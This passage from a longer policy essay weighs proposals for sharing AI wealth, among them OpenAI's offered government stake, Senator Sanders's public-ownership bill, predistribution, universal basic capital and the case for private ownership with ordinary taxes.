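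The two proposed funds are very different. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a fund that would start with donated shares and invest in diversified, long-term assets, giving citizens a stake in many industries. Sanders's bill would require AI companies to hand over voting shares, and the fund would stay invested in those companies. Altman told Sanders at a June meeting that he agreed the public should own equity but could not support 50%.

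In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, an article for Project Syndicate, Hill and Menke value 5% stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia at about $800 billion in total. They understand Altman's fund as one the government would gradually use up. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while prices rose by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years, or about $400 a year per American, and have no shares left. Hill and Menke would rather build a permanent fund that spends only part of its returns, but they judge even Sanders's plan too small because it could not cover the government's growing shortfall. Covering that shortfall is an odd test for a policy meant to share the gains from AI.

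### The stakes the government already has

While Congress debates funds, the administration has been acquiring shares through individual deals. In August 2025 it converted $8.9 billion it had promised Intel but not yet paid into a passive 9.9% stake of 433.3 million shares, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. By July 2026 the stake was worth about five times as much, Wilkins and Tucker report, or roughly $45 billion.

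Other deals listed by CBS News include a 10% stake in the mining company Trilogy Metals for $35.6 million, the right to buy 5% of Lithium Americas in return for delaying its loan payments, and about 2% of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. The government also has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto certain company decisions without owning a large part of the business.

The government's Intel shares have been an excellent investment so far, but no citizen has received anything from them directly. Schena (2026), who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, explains in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that income from the government's holdings goes back to the government with no set purpose. Trump called for a national wealth fund in an executive order in February 2025, but none exists. DeHaven says the President cannot create one by order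 alone.

The table below shows what each holding would pay if its owner spent 5% of its value every year and divided the money equally among 340 million people.

| Holding | Value | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the companies in the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | About $1,030 |
| 5% of six large AI companies | $800 billion | About $118 |
| The government's Intel shares | About $45 billion | About $6.50 |
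| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | About $6 |

OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake would not do much for anyone unless the much larger companies joined in, and none of them has publicly agreed to.

Trump said in June that the public could essentially become a partner in AI companies, but his advisers disagree about how. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a wealth fund, Munis reports, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into children's investment accounts. Trump is now considering a stake in Nvidia. He told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" to take one but worried about accusations of insider trading, and he has not raised the idea with the company. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports Bessent's objection that Nvidia does not need the government's help.

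Bessent's objection is a good one if the government buys shares at the market price. The Harvard economist John Campbell makes a similar point in *Sovereign Wealth Funds*, a Kent Clark Center survey of economists. He thinks private markets already have plenty of money to invest and the government should use its revenue to pay down the national debt. This reasoning applies to a fund that buys shares with tax revenue, but not to shares that companies give away or hand over as tax.

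### A regulator that owns shares

DeHaven's main objection is that the federal government already buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can take them to court. He compares a government that also owns shares in them to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. If the government owned part of Intel and none of its rivals, even honest officials would have a reason to steer contracts towards Intel.

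Sanders's bill would avoid some of this, because the public would own half of every large AI company and gain nothing by favouring one over another. But the public would then have a financial interest in siding with the industry against everyone outside it, including authors who sue over copyright and people who live beside a noisy data centre. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, objects that public ownership would tie the public interest to the companies' profits and valuations. If a new safety law cut the value of AI companies by 10%, a $1,000 payment under the Sanders plan would fall to $900, and the companies would tell voters that the law was the reason.

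A profit tax has a milder form of the same problem, since a government that depends on the revenue also loses money when it regulates. Voters rarely notice that loss, though, because they don't receive a smaller cheque. Non-voting shares would remove the government's power over the companies but wouldn't weaken its interest in the share price. The bill would have the commission put safety and workers' welfare ahead of returns and publish its votes every quarter. These rules protect the way the commission votes, but they don't cover the members of Congress who write the safety laws and face voters waiting for their payments.

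A company may offer the government shares in the hope of gentler treatment. Ziady reports that the government had held up new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in the weeks before news of the 5% offer, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* suggests that close ties to the government before a share sale could shield OpenAI from regulation. The arrangement would be safer if Congress set the terms in a public law and a body with no say over model releases held the shares.

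### Falling prices, bailouts and property rights

AI shares could crash. Schena asks what happens if the companies turn out to be uncompetitive or unprofitable, and he doubts that Washington has the discipline to run a fund well. Sanders replies that the public would have paid nothing for the shares. That is true, but a drop in payments from $1,000 a person to $400 would still hurt a family that had come to rely on the money.

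The case for holding AI shares is stronger for people who lose their jobs to AI. They need money most if AI succeeds, which is also when the shares would be worth most. If AI disappoints, the shares fall, but fewer people lose their jobs to it. The shares therefore work a little like insurance, and diversifying beyond AI, as OpenAI's plan would, weakens it. The insurance is imperfect because today's leading company may not be the one whose AI replaces these workers, but a fund with shares in all the AI companies would cover most of that risk.

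Ownership could also lead the government to bail out the companies. A government that holds a large stake in a company, and has promised citizens income from it, will find it hard to let that company fail. The Decoder compares this to the banks of 2008, which the government saved because it was too closely tied to them. Altman said in 2025 that the market should deal with OpenAI if its bets were wrong, although the company was also asking the White House for grants, loans and loan guarantees to help expand industrial capacity.

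The Sanders bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue an AI company. Congress could still vote other money for a rescue, and the fund's shares would give it a reason to. The risk grows with the size of the stake. It would make no sense for a government to spend $100 billion to save shares worth $42.6 billion, but a government that held $7 trillion in shares might spend a great deal. A government that owned no shares might also step in if enough hospitals and banks depended on the company's models.

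Opponents on the right also see the bill as theft. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists property rights and discouraged investment among the main counterarguments. The bill calls the levy an excise tax on AI activity, and governments do not compensate people for ordinary taxes. The courts would have to decide whether a levy counts as a tax if a company can pay it only with its own shares and the state ends up with half the company's votes.

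The moral objection is weaker than it first looks, because a permanent 50% tax on profits would cost the owners about as much as the stake, and people who dislike such a tax usually call it bad policy rather than theft. One real difference is that the stake carries votes, while a taxpayer still runs her own company. Another is timing, since somebody who invested in 2024 had no warning, whereas the founder of a company that reaches $200 million in sales in 2032 would have known the rule from the start. A smaller stake that rose over several years would answer much of this complaint and make the jump at the threshold less abrupt.

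### What the polls found

The idea is popular, at least in outline. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026) surveyed 1,690 American adults between 18 and 29 June and randomly divided them into two groups. Support for the proposed legislation was 69% in the group whose question did not name its sponsor and 64% in the group whose question named Sanders. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* quotes the question that named Sanders, under which the companies would "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public".

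Verasight's margin of error is 2.8 points for the whole sample, which implies about 4 points for each half. The gap between 69% and 64% could therefore be due to chance. Without Sanders's name, 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans supported the plan. With his name, Republican support was 48%. That difference is larger, but it comes from a small number of people.

The wording of the question matters more than the name. An earlier poll, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), asked in February 2025 about a wealth fund "owned by the federal government". Only 36% were in favour, with 37% against and 27% not sure. The polls differ in date and sample, and the earlier question did not mention AI or free shares. Still, a fund that belongs to "the American public" sounds more attractive than one that belongs to the federal government, and the fund in the Sanders bill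 would fit both descriptions. Neither question mentioned that the state would gain votes in the companies, or that existing shareholders, including people with pensions, would lose half their holding.

Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to judge the safety of AI models. The government was chosen by 30% and Anthropic by 14%, so more than half picked neither. Many people who want a share of the money may not want the government to run AI companies.

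### Giving the shares to individuals

The government can avoid being an owner by passing the shares on to citizens. Individual accounts would also make it harder for a later Congress to spend the money on something else, because taking shares out of someone's account is more visible than changing a budget. If the six companies each gave 5%, every American could have about $2,350 in shares.

The 2025 tax law created Trump Accounts, which hold investments for children under 18. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each child born from 2025 through 2028. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the Treasury planned to enrol up to 60 million children automatically, and the first enrolments took place in October. Most of these children are too old for the $1,000, so their accounts start empty unless a parent or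 donor adds money.

Musk's promised shares could go into these accounts. He first offered one SpaceX share per child, in reply to Anthropic's announcement of its fund, and then raised the offer to two, which would be worth about $292 at October's price of about $146 a share. CNN notes that in 2021 he offered to sell $6 billion of Tesla stock for the World Food Programme if it could show how the money would solve world hunger, and that he does not appear to have donated the money. The gift would put each child's money into one company, and it leaves out adults, who are the people at risk of losing their jobs to AI.

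Cannon (2026), a technology investor who advised the Obama White House, proposes investment accounts for adults in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*. The government or philanthropists would put $1,000 or $5,000 per person into an index of technology shares, and account holders could cash out gains every couple of years. At $1,000 each, accounts would cost about $270 billion for all adults, or $190 billion if limited to households with less than $500,000 in wealth. A trial with a million people at $5,000 each would cost $5 billion. She cites a Gallup finding that only 58% of American adults own any shares.

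Her figures for the benefits depend on returns from an exceptional decade. The Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, returned 21% a year over the past ten years, which would have turned $1,000 into $6,727. At 7% a year, $1,000 would grow to $1,967 over ten years.

Once people can sell their shares, many will, and those who need cash soonest will sell first, as many Russians did with their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s. Also, 340 million people with a few shares each have little influence over a company unless somebody votes on their behalf, whereas a fund with a 5% stake can at least speak to the chief executive.

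Cannon also suggests directing the money to people in industries where unemployment has risen to one and a half times its ten-year average. This would reach the right people, but late. Someone who receives $5,000 of shares in the month she loses her job may have to sell them to pay the rent, and would then miss the growth that the accounts are meant to provide.

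## Predistribution: fair institutions before the gains arrive

In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning argue that basic income and the windfall clause come too late. Huang is a researcher at Anthropic, and Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They favour predistribution, which means shaping who earns and owns what before taxes and transfers.

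They describe two possible futures. In one, a few people with capital and skills use AI to become extremely rich, while most others live on a basic income and hope that nobody cuts it. In the other, before advanced AI arrives, people all over the world already have electricity, internet access, AI tools and the skills to use them. Some spend a few hours a week running small businesses and leave most of the tasks to AI agents.

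### Why later may be too late

Huang and Manning give three reasons for acting now. First, if AI brings abundance, it could narrow old gaps between rich and poor countries, but people without basic technology and skills would miss out. Second, AI could disrupt nearly every industry at once. Even if only 15% of people lost their jobs or part of their pay, Huang and Manning think a welfare state might lose the broad support it needs to fund itself. Third, AI is advancing so fast that by the time voters want large transfers, the people who would have to pay may be powerful enough to refuse.

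The 15% claim is doubtful. American unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, and Congress sent money to most adults that spring. It borrowed the money and the payments soon ended, but mass unemployment evidently didn't destroy support for transfers.

The last reason is more serious, though history is less one-sided than Huang and Manning suggest. They cite the robber barons, American industrialists of the late nineteenth century, as an example of rich people rewriting the rules in their own favour. But the US introduced a permanent federal income tax in 1913, and by 1944 its top rate was 94%, although this correction came much too late to help the steelworkers of the 1890s.

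*Predistribution over Redistribution*, an earlier version of their argument from the Collective Intelligence Project, uses the example of the Bell telephone monopoly. Bell's revenue peaked at about 0.4% of world output, and the US government broke the company up. Huang and Manning infer that governments would probably split, regulate or nationalise an AI giant before it owed much under a windfall clause. But a government strong enough to do that could also tax the company, which makes the example awkward for their argument.

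Governments have reason to act early even if they will still have the power to redistribute the gains later. Suppose investors think an AI company has a one in ten chance of being worth $10 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Ignoring interest, the company sells for $1 trillion, and a government can buy a tenth of it for $100 billion. If the company succeeds, citizens own $1 trillion of it and nobody has to take anything from the other shareholders. A government that waits must raise the same $1 trillion from owners who have strong reason to resist. The early purchase is not a bargain, because the government has a nine in ten chance of losing the $100 billion, but it can be made as an ordinary budget decision.

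### A word that is hard to define

According to *Power, Predistribution, and Social Justice* (O'Neill, 2019), the political scientist Jacob Hacker popularised the word "predistribution" with a paper for a 2011 conference in Oslo, though it had also been used in 2005. Hacker meant the way markets distribute rewards before taxes and benefits. He argued that changes in the rules on unions, finance and executive pay had favoured people at the top, and that relying on taxes and benefits to undo this provokes a backlash. The LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, cites research that working-class voters left the Democratic Party as it shifted its support from unions and public jobs to tax-funded transfers. That fits Hacker's argument, although much else changed in American politics over the same decades.

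Ed Miliband, then leader of Britain's Labour Party, adopted the word "predistribution" in 2012. According to the New Statesman, the idea appealed to people wondering what Labour was for when there was little money to spend, but it quickly drew mockery. O'Neill and Williamson (2012), in *The Promise of Predistribution*, welcomed the idea but warned that an unambitious version would achieve little. They favoured Meade's proposals for a capital stake for every citizen and heavy taxes on large gifts and inheritances. In their view, serious predistribution shifts taxes from income to wealth rather than abolishing them.

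Ava Liu of Harvard Law School thinks predistribution is still ill-defined. In *Defining Predistribution*, part of a 2026 symposium on the law blog Balkinization, Liu objects that the usual definitions are "residual". They cover whatever a government does about inequality apart from taxing and paying benefits, so they don't explain what these policies have in common.

O'Neill had already argued that even this leftover category is not distinct. A tax-funded health service looks like redistribution, but it also lets workers refuse a bad job without losing their medical care, so employers have to offer more. A large enough basic income has the same effect. O'Neill also cites work by the economists Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva, who found that executives bargain less hard for pay when the top tax rate is high, so a tax can reduce inequality in pre-tax pay. Laws that weaken unions shape the market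 too, but they increase inequality. He concluded that predistribution is an aim or effect that a policy may have, not a separate class of policies.

Liu defines predistribution as the distribution of power over economic outcomes, according to the abstract of her article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on Technology Governance in the Age of AI* (2026). She divides it into bargaining power and incentives, public production, ownership, and governance and control. Her definition is an improvement because it identifies power as the common element. But she also describes predistribution as acting on production before market outcomes exist, so O'Neill's objection to Hacker applies to her too. Firms produce and governments tax all the time, so an economy has no moment "before" the state steps in.

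Liu focuses mainly on governance. She finds that American labour law excludes workers from decisions about technology, while employment and tax law encourage firms to automate. She would give workers a say in these decisions. This could help a nurse whose hospital is choosing an AI system. It would do less about a new company that runs on AI agents from the start, has no staff to consult and undercuts the hospital's suppliers.

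### Skills, compute, ownership and competition

Huang and Manning would begin with people's abilities, through AI literacy programmes, models that work well in more languages, and prizes for AI that improves teaching, health care or job matching. O'Neill and Williamson described the limit of such plans before anyone applied them to AI. Training can help one person leave a supermarket or a care home for a better job, but somebody will still have to do that work.

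To widen access to AI, Huang and Manning propose that international funds pay for electricity, fast internet and computing power in poorer countries, and that AI companies charge less there. They also suggest treating compute as a public utility, with a basic allocation for every citizen and organisation. The value of an allocation depends on whether people may sell it or rent it out. If chips become the scarce resource, as Growiec and colleagues expect, a retired bus driver could earn an income by renting her allocation to a hospital. If she isn't allowed to, it is worth little more to her than a free subscription. Huang and Manning accept that the scheme would need extensive international coordination, because countries compete for the same chips.

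Public compute would also help people check what AI companies are doing. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, warned in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that only people with access to chips will be able to do that research.

Their ideas for wider ownership include a national wealth fund, worker-owned companies and an "AI bond" that pays savers a fixed return plus a dividend from the AI industry. A family with no savings cannot buy the bond, so it would depend on whatever part of the dividend went to the public. In another example, a trucking company gives up shares in return for approval to run driverless lorries. The drivers it replaces receive some of the shares, so they would at least gain from the machines that took their jobs. But a lorry's safety does not depend on how many shares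 its owner hands over, so it would be wiser to link the share transfer to tax credits or loans, which they also suggest.

Competition gets little attention in either of their essays, apart from support for open-source AI, which anyone can run and modify. It deserves more, because when several companies sell similar models, customers receive much of the gain through lower prices. But in Jackson and Kanik's model, firms adopt AI faster when no monopolist keeps the price up, so translators lose their income sooner. Competition between model makers also doesn't reduce the profits of whoever owns the scarce chips.

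The Roosevelt Institute (2025), an American think tank, would change market rules such as labour law and corporate governance as far as possible, and use redistribution for what remains. Law & Liberty's *Predistribution* objects that measures such as higher minimum wages and stronger unions distort market signals and discourage productivity. With AI, higher wages can also encourage employers to automate. If the wage in a call centre rises from $18 an hour to $25, an AI system that does the same work for $20 becomes worth buying. Meade had similar doubts about relying on unions to raise pay, which is partly why he preferred to spread ownership of capital.

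Access has the widest political appeal of these tools. *AI Policy Should Focus on Diffusion, Not Redistribution*, from the conservative City Journal, opposes much of the progressive programme but also supports getting more people to use AI.

### AI that the public builds

A government could also make AI itself. On the blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill tries to use one tool both to share the money from AI and to influence how AI behaves. They would instead share the money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on the energy that data centres use. To influence AI's behaviour, they want an "AI Public Option", meaning models that public institutions build and run under democratic control. Nobody would have to use these models, but private companies would have to do at least as well to win customers.

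Their example of this is Apertus, a Swiss language model. Public servants and university researchers built it with properly licensed data, on supercomputers the public already owned. Schneier and Sanders admit that it doesn't seriously compete with the leading American models on performance, but they rate it far ahead on transparency, sustainability and compliance with European rules, including copyright.

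In the Swiss case, public money was already paying for most of the staff and computers. Schneier and Sanders don't say who would pay for something bigger. A public model at the frontier would be extremely expensive, given that Anthropic alone has about $900 billion in multi-year commitments, mostly for computing. A more realistic plan would be a model some way behind the leaders, funded by part of Warren's energy tax. The model would also need independent managers and published training data, because a government that directly controlled it would be tempted to slant its answers to citizens.

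A model like that would hold down prices for jobs it can do well, such as explaining a benefits letter, but would hardly affect the price of the most advanced work. Its value also depends on who owns the hardware. If the public model runs on rented chips, the rent still goes to private data centre owners, whereas running it in a public computing centre would keep that money in public hands.

Schneier and Sanders cite Norway as a warning against public shareholding, because the wealth fund's stakes in oil companies haven't made those companies greener and the government's dependence on oil has held back its climate policy. But Norway taxes oil at 78%, as Huang and Manning note, so it would depend on oil revenue even if its fund owned no oil shares. The example is therefore also a warning against relying heavily on an AI tax.

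### Does access narrow the gaps?

Experiments have had mixed results. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant at different times. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved by about 30%, while the best agents worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality.

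*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports a similar pattern from an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom were given GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with below-average initial scores improved by 43%, and the others by 17%. On a task chosen to be beyond the model, consultants using it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it.

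Access to AI widened the gap between strong and weak performers in running a business, which is less like a set task. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues followed 640 small business owners in Kenya for five months. They randomly gave some an AI adviser over WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide. The adviser made no difference on average, but owners who had been doing well gained roughly 15% to 20%, while those who had been doing badly ended up 8% to 10% worse off. The struggling owners had asked it about harder problems.

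The experiments suggest that AI helps weaker workers most when a good answer is fairly standard and the tool can pass on what the best workers already do. It helps them less when they must judge whether the advice is good, which is a reason to pair access with training. None of the three experiments shows who keeps the gain. If a new support agent performs almost as well as a veteran, the employer may stop paying veterans more, which would narrow the gap between workers but widen the one between workers and shareholders. The experiments also used AI as an assistant, with models from 2023 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about systems that do the whole job.

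### If there is little work left

Skills and access are worth less if AI replaces most labour. In the earlier example, the bottom 90% earn 60% of wages and 10% of capital income. One policy might train people so well that everyone earns the same wage, which is more than any school system could manage. Another might give the public 30% of all capital for free and pay out the income from it equally. The table shows how much each policy would add to the income of the bottom 90%.

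| Economy | Equal wages | 30% public stake |
|---|---|---|
| Output 100, 60% to wages | 18 | 9.6 |
| Output 200, 20% to wages | 12 | 38.4 |
| Output 200, 5% to wages | 3 | 45.6 |

Training is the better policy while most income comes from work, and it becomes nearly irrelevant once most income comes from capital.

Huang and Manning reply that predistribution matters even more under full automation, because people could own AI assets, delegate work to AI or use it for goals other than work. Ownership answers the objection, but delegation mostly doesn't. If anyone can send an AI agent to do a company's bookkeeping, the price of bookkeeping falls to roughly the cost of the chips and electricity, and the person who sent the agent earns almost nothing unless she owns something scarce. Using AI to learn the piano or write a family history is worth having, but it doesn't provide an income.

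The objection shows that training and access are not enough on their own, but it does not weaken the case for spreading ownership of capital. Rawls's property-owning democracy included both training and widely held capital. Training is still worth paying for, since nobody knows how far or how fast the labour share will fall, and someone who retrains next year may get another fifteen years of wages from it.

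Universal basic capital, an endowment of income-earning assets for everyone, goes furthest on ownership. Huang and Manning prefer it to a basic income because assets can grow and pass to children. They point to the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education, home loans and business loans, and to federal mortgage programmes that helped families build up trillions of dollars in housing wealth. But lenders and officials often shut Black families out of those loans, and the effects of that exclusion also passed to their children. Because an endowment compounds, it is especially important to include everyone at the start.

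In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California to explore the idea, along with severance standards and worker ownership, according to Savage Minds' *AI Populism Could Redeem the AI Transition*. Thad Williamson has suggested a much larger endowment than any of the current accounts. His plan, described in a Fabian Society book review, would give each child $50,000 in money, shares and help with buying property, released in stages. With about 3.6 million births a year, this would cost the US around $180 billion annually.

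At a 5% return, a $50,000 endowment yields $2,500 a year. Replacing a $30,000 wage would take $600,000 per person, or $162 trillion for 270 million adults, 23 times the value of the fund in Senator Sanders's bill. No government could give out that much at today's prices. The endowment would do more if AI raised the income from capital. In the example economy that income quadruples, so the same $50,000 might yield up to $10,000 a year, or less if part of the gain went to new investment. That would help a family substantially but still be far less than a wage.

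Universal basic capital appeals both to people who want to fix the starting rules and to people who want to correct the result. The state usually has to tax somebody to pay for it, as with any transfer, but the recipient gets it before she enters the market and can use it there. Meade thought a man with property could "snap his fingers" at those he must rely on for an income, because he could live on his capital for a while. A basic income provides some of that independence too, as O'Neill points out, but only for as long as the government keeps paying.

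Universal basic capital can be closer to either of the two, depending on the rules for selling assets. If people can never sell them and receive only the returns, they have a basic income whose size depends on the market. If they can sell, they have real control, but some will lose everything to bad luck, debt or fraud and need help anyway. Their children would start with nothing unless the state gave them an endowment too. Meade proposed combining private property with a publicly owned fund that paid every citizen, so that someone who had spent her own capital would still have an income from the fund.

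## Private ownership with ordinary taxes

Opponents of special schemes for AI would leave AI companies with their present owners and tax them like any other business. They can accept that some people will need help and that a few founders will become extremely rich, but they doubt that either gives the public a claim to shares in one particular industry.

### Did the owners come by their shares fairly?

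Nobody had to buy a share in Anthropic or OpenAI. Early investors risked money they could easily have lost, engineers took shares in place of higher salaries, and later buyers paid what the sellers asked. Nozick would conclude, as he did about Chamberlain's earnings, that these owners are entitled to their shares, whatever happens to their price.

A levy like the one in Senator Sanders's bill is also hard to reconcile with Rawls, who defended taxes on the ground that the government announces them before people make their plans. Suppose an engineer turned down $400,000 a year at a bank for $200,000 and shares in an AI company. The levy takes half of the shares she accepted in place of the higher salary, while her friend at the bank loses nothing. This is a good objection to a sudden levy on one industry, but it doesn't apply to a gift such as Anthropic's fund, and it has little force against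 a tax on all companies' profits that Congress passes now and collects from 2030.

Entitlement also depends on how somebody first acquired something. The English philosopher John Locke held that a person may claim unowned land if he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. In Nozick's version, the Lockean proviso, claiming something must not leave other people worse off than if it had stayed free for all to use, so nobody may claim the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. People whose work trained the models might complain that AI companies have fenced off a common store of knowledge in much the same way.

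But copying a text does not use it up, so a rival can still train on the same web pages. Nozick argued that a researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals anyone can buy may set his own price, because he has taken nothing away from anybody. A translator who loses clients to a chatbot has no claim under the proviso either, since Nozick excluded the harm a seller suffers from new competition.

The proviso might still matter if AI replaced nearly all work. Nozick thought private property makes everyone so much better off that only a catastrophe could violate the proviso. But a person with no capital could be worse off than if she were free to farm common land, if nobody would pay for her work and other people already owned all the land and machines. She would then have a claim to compensation from property owners in general, so AI shareholders would owe her no more than landlords would.

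Nozick's principle of rectification, his rule for correcting past wrongs, gives some authors a better case. It is based on what people would have held if the wrong had not happened. In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued over books that the company had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was legal but that building a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* lists the settlement among the company's 2025 costs. If Anthropic had bought a copy of each book instead, the author would have earned a few dollars in royalties.

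Someone who thinks training without permission is itself a wrong would instead ask what licence fee the author could have negotiated. That fee might be far more than $3,000, but it would not give the author a share of the company.

Nobody can work out what the millions of people who wrote forum posts would have received. Nozick allowed that when records are inadequate, a rough rule might have to do, such as arranging society to benefit the worst-off group. But he assumed that the victims of past injustice are especially likely to be among the poorest, which does not fit programmers and journalists well. So his theory supports payments to identifiable authors but gives little support for payments to the public as a whole.

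### How much of the gain reaches users

Even if a few people own the companies, their customers may receive most of the benefit. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus used data on productivity and profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to estimate who gained from new technology. He estimated that innovating firms at first kept about 7% of each productivity gain as extra profit, while the rest reached customers through lower prices. The firms' share then shrank by around 20% a year as rivals caught up.

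Suppose an invention saves $100 a year forever, and the innovator keeps $7 of that in the first year and 20% less each year after. Discounted at 9% a year, the savings are worth about $1,200 today and the innovator's part about $26. That is 2.2% of the total, which was Nordhaus's estimate.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, cite his figure as around 3% and find a similar pattern for chatbots. In March 2026 they offered each of about 1,900 American users a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all generative AI tools for a month. From the share who accepted at each price, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50 to do so. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year. Consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for these tools in 2025.

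In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen estimates that the technology's total value to American users had reached $183 billion by July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

The survey asked about hypothetical money, which people are often careless with. But 12% of users refused even $500, and counting them at $500 probably makes the total too low. The comparison with revenue is less reliable because it leaves out what businesses pay. Anthropic alone took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, more than 11,900 of its customers spend at least $100,000 a year.

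Most users value chatbots at less than the average. Half would give up every chatbot for a month for about $11, or $137 a year. But richer people don't value the tools much more than poorer people do, and a college degree makes no measurable difference, so these gains are spread far more evenly than share ownership.

AI prices are still falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost 30 cents a question to score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions, and under 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest just after a new level of performance appears, perhaps because companies can charge a premium only until rivals match it. *The Price of Progress*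 (2025) finds a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

Investors' subsidies to users can't explain much of the fall in prices. If customers were paying only half the true cost, ending the subsidy would double the price, which would undo about three months of that fall.

Low prices are a poor substitute for an income, though. If a translator who earned $45,000 now earns $20,000 in a shop, her cost of living would have to fall by 56% for her to buy what she bought before. If half of her old budget went on rent, food and transport, and those prices stayed the same, she would need $22,500 for them alone, so she would be worse off even if everything else were free.

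Nordhaus's estimate is little comfort to her either. It is an average over half a century in which most people kept their jobs and wages rose with productivity, and it ends before today's largest technology companies became dominant. A small percentage can also be a great deal of money. If a company created $45 trillion in value and its owners captured 2.2% of it, they would have about $1 trillion, though everyone else would have gained far more in total.

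A defender of private ownership can answer that a worker who loses her job to AI needs unemployment pay and a decent minimum income, as a miner does when a pit closes, and that general taxes can fund both. This answer is sensible as long as general taxes collect enough from the people who gained.

### Why AI is not an oil field

Senator Sanders points to the public funds of Norway and Alaska as models. Cameron (2026) replies in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies rarely pay dividends. Kahawatungu notes that Anthropic, in its registration statement, does not expect to pay one "in the foreseeable future". A fund could raise cash by selling shares, but it would lose the votes attached to them, so Cameron argues that the government can't keep both its income and its influence. Cameron also doubts the $7 trillion valuation, arguing that investors would pay less for companies half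 owned by a government that intends to slow them down.

A country can also leave its oil in the ground for ten years and sell it then, and no company can move the field abroad to escape the tax. An AI model, by contrast, loses value within months, and the people who could build the next one can resign. If its price fell 13-fold each year, a service that sold for $1,000 would sell for about $6 two years later.

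The leading AI companies have rivals close behind them, including some that release their models for free. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best downloadable models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best closed model's lead over the best downloadable one at 3.3% in March 2026, though that was up from 0.5% in August 2024. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from free models is smaller than it looks, because the leading companies' own models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

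The accounts of the leading companies show how uncertain their profits are. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers, and many of its largest clients could cut their spending at any time, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that the company needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to pay for the computing power it has ordered. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and earned $13 billion, with close to half of the spending going to its supplier Microsoft, regardless of who owned OpenAI's shares.

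Norway's fund spreads its risk. According to Prospect, it uses income from oil, which will run out, to buy small stakes in thousands of companies around the world. It now holds more than $390,000 per citizen. A fund that held only AI shares would instead tie the public's savings to one industry. American Action Forum's *AI* adds that the market leader keeps changing, so a government that bought shares in particular companies would have to guess the winners. It also predicts that business customers would start choosing AI tools for their political connections.

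Much of this is persuasive against buying AI shares at today's prices, but less so against taking a share of whatever profits appear. If competition wipes out the profits, a tax on them costs the companies nothing, and their customers already have the gain. If it doesn't, the owners will earn lasting rents like those that make oil worth taxing heavily. Investors who value Anthropic at over $1 trillion evidently expect large profits.

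### What ordinary taxes collect

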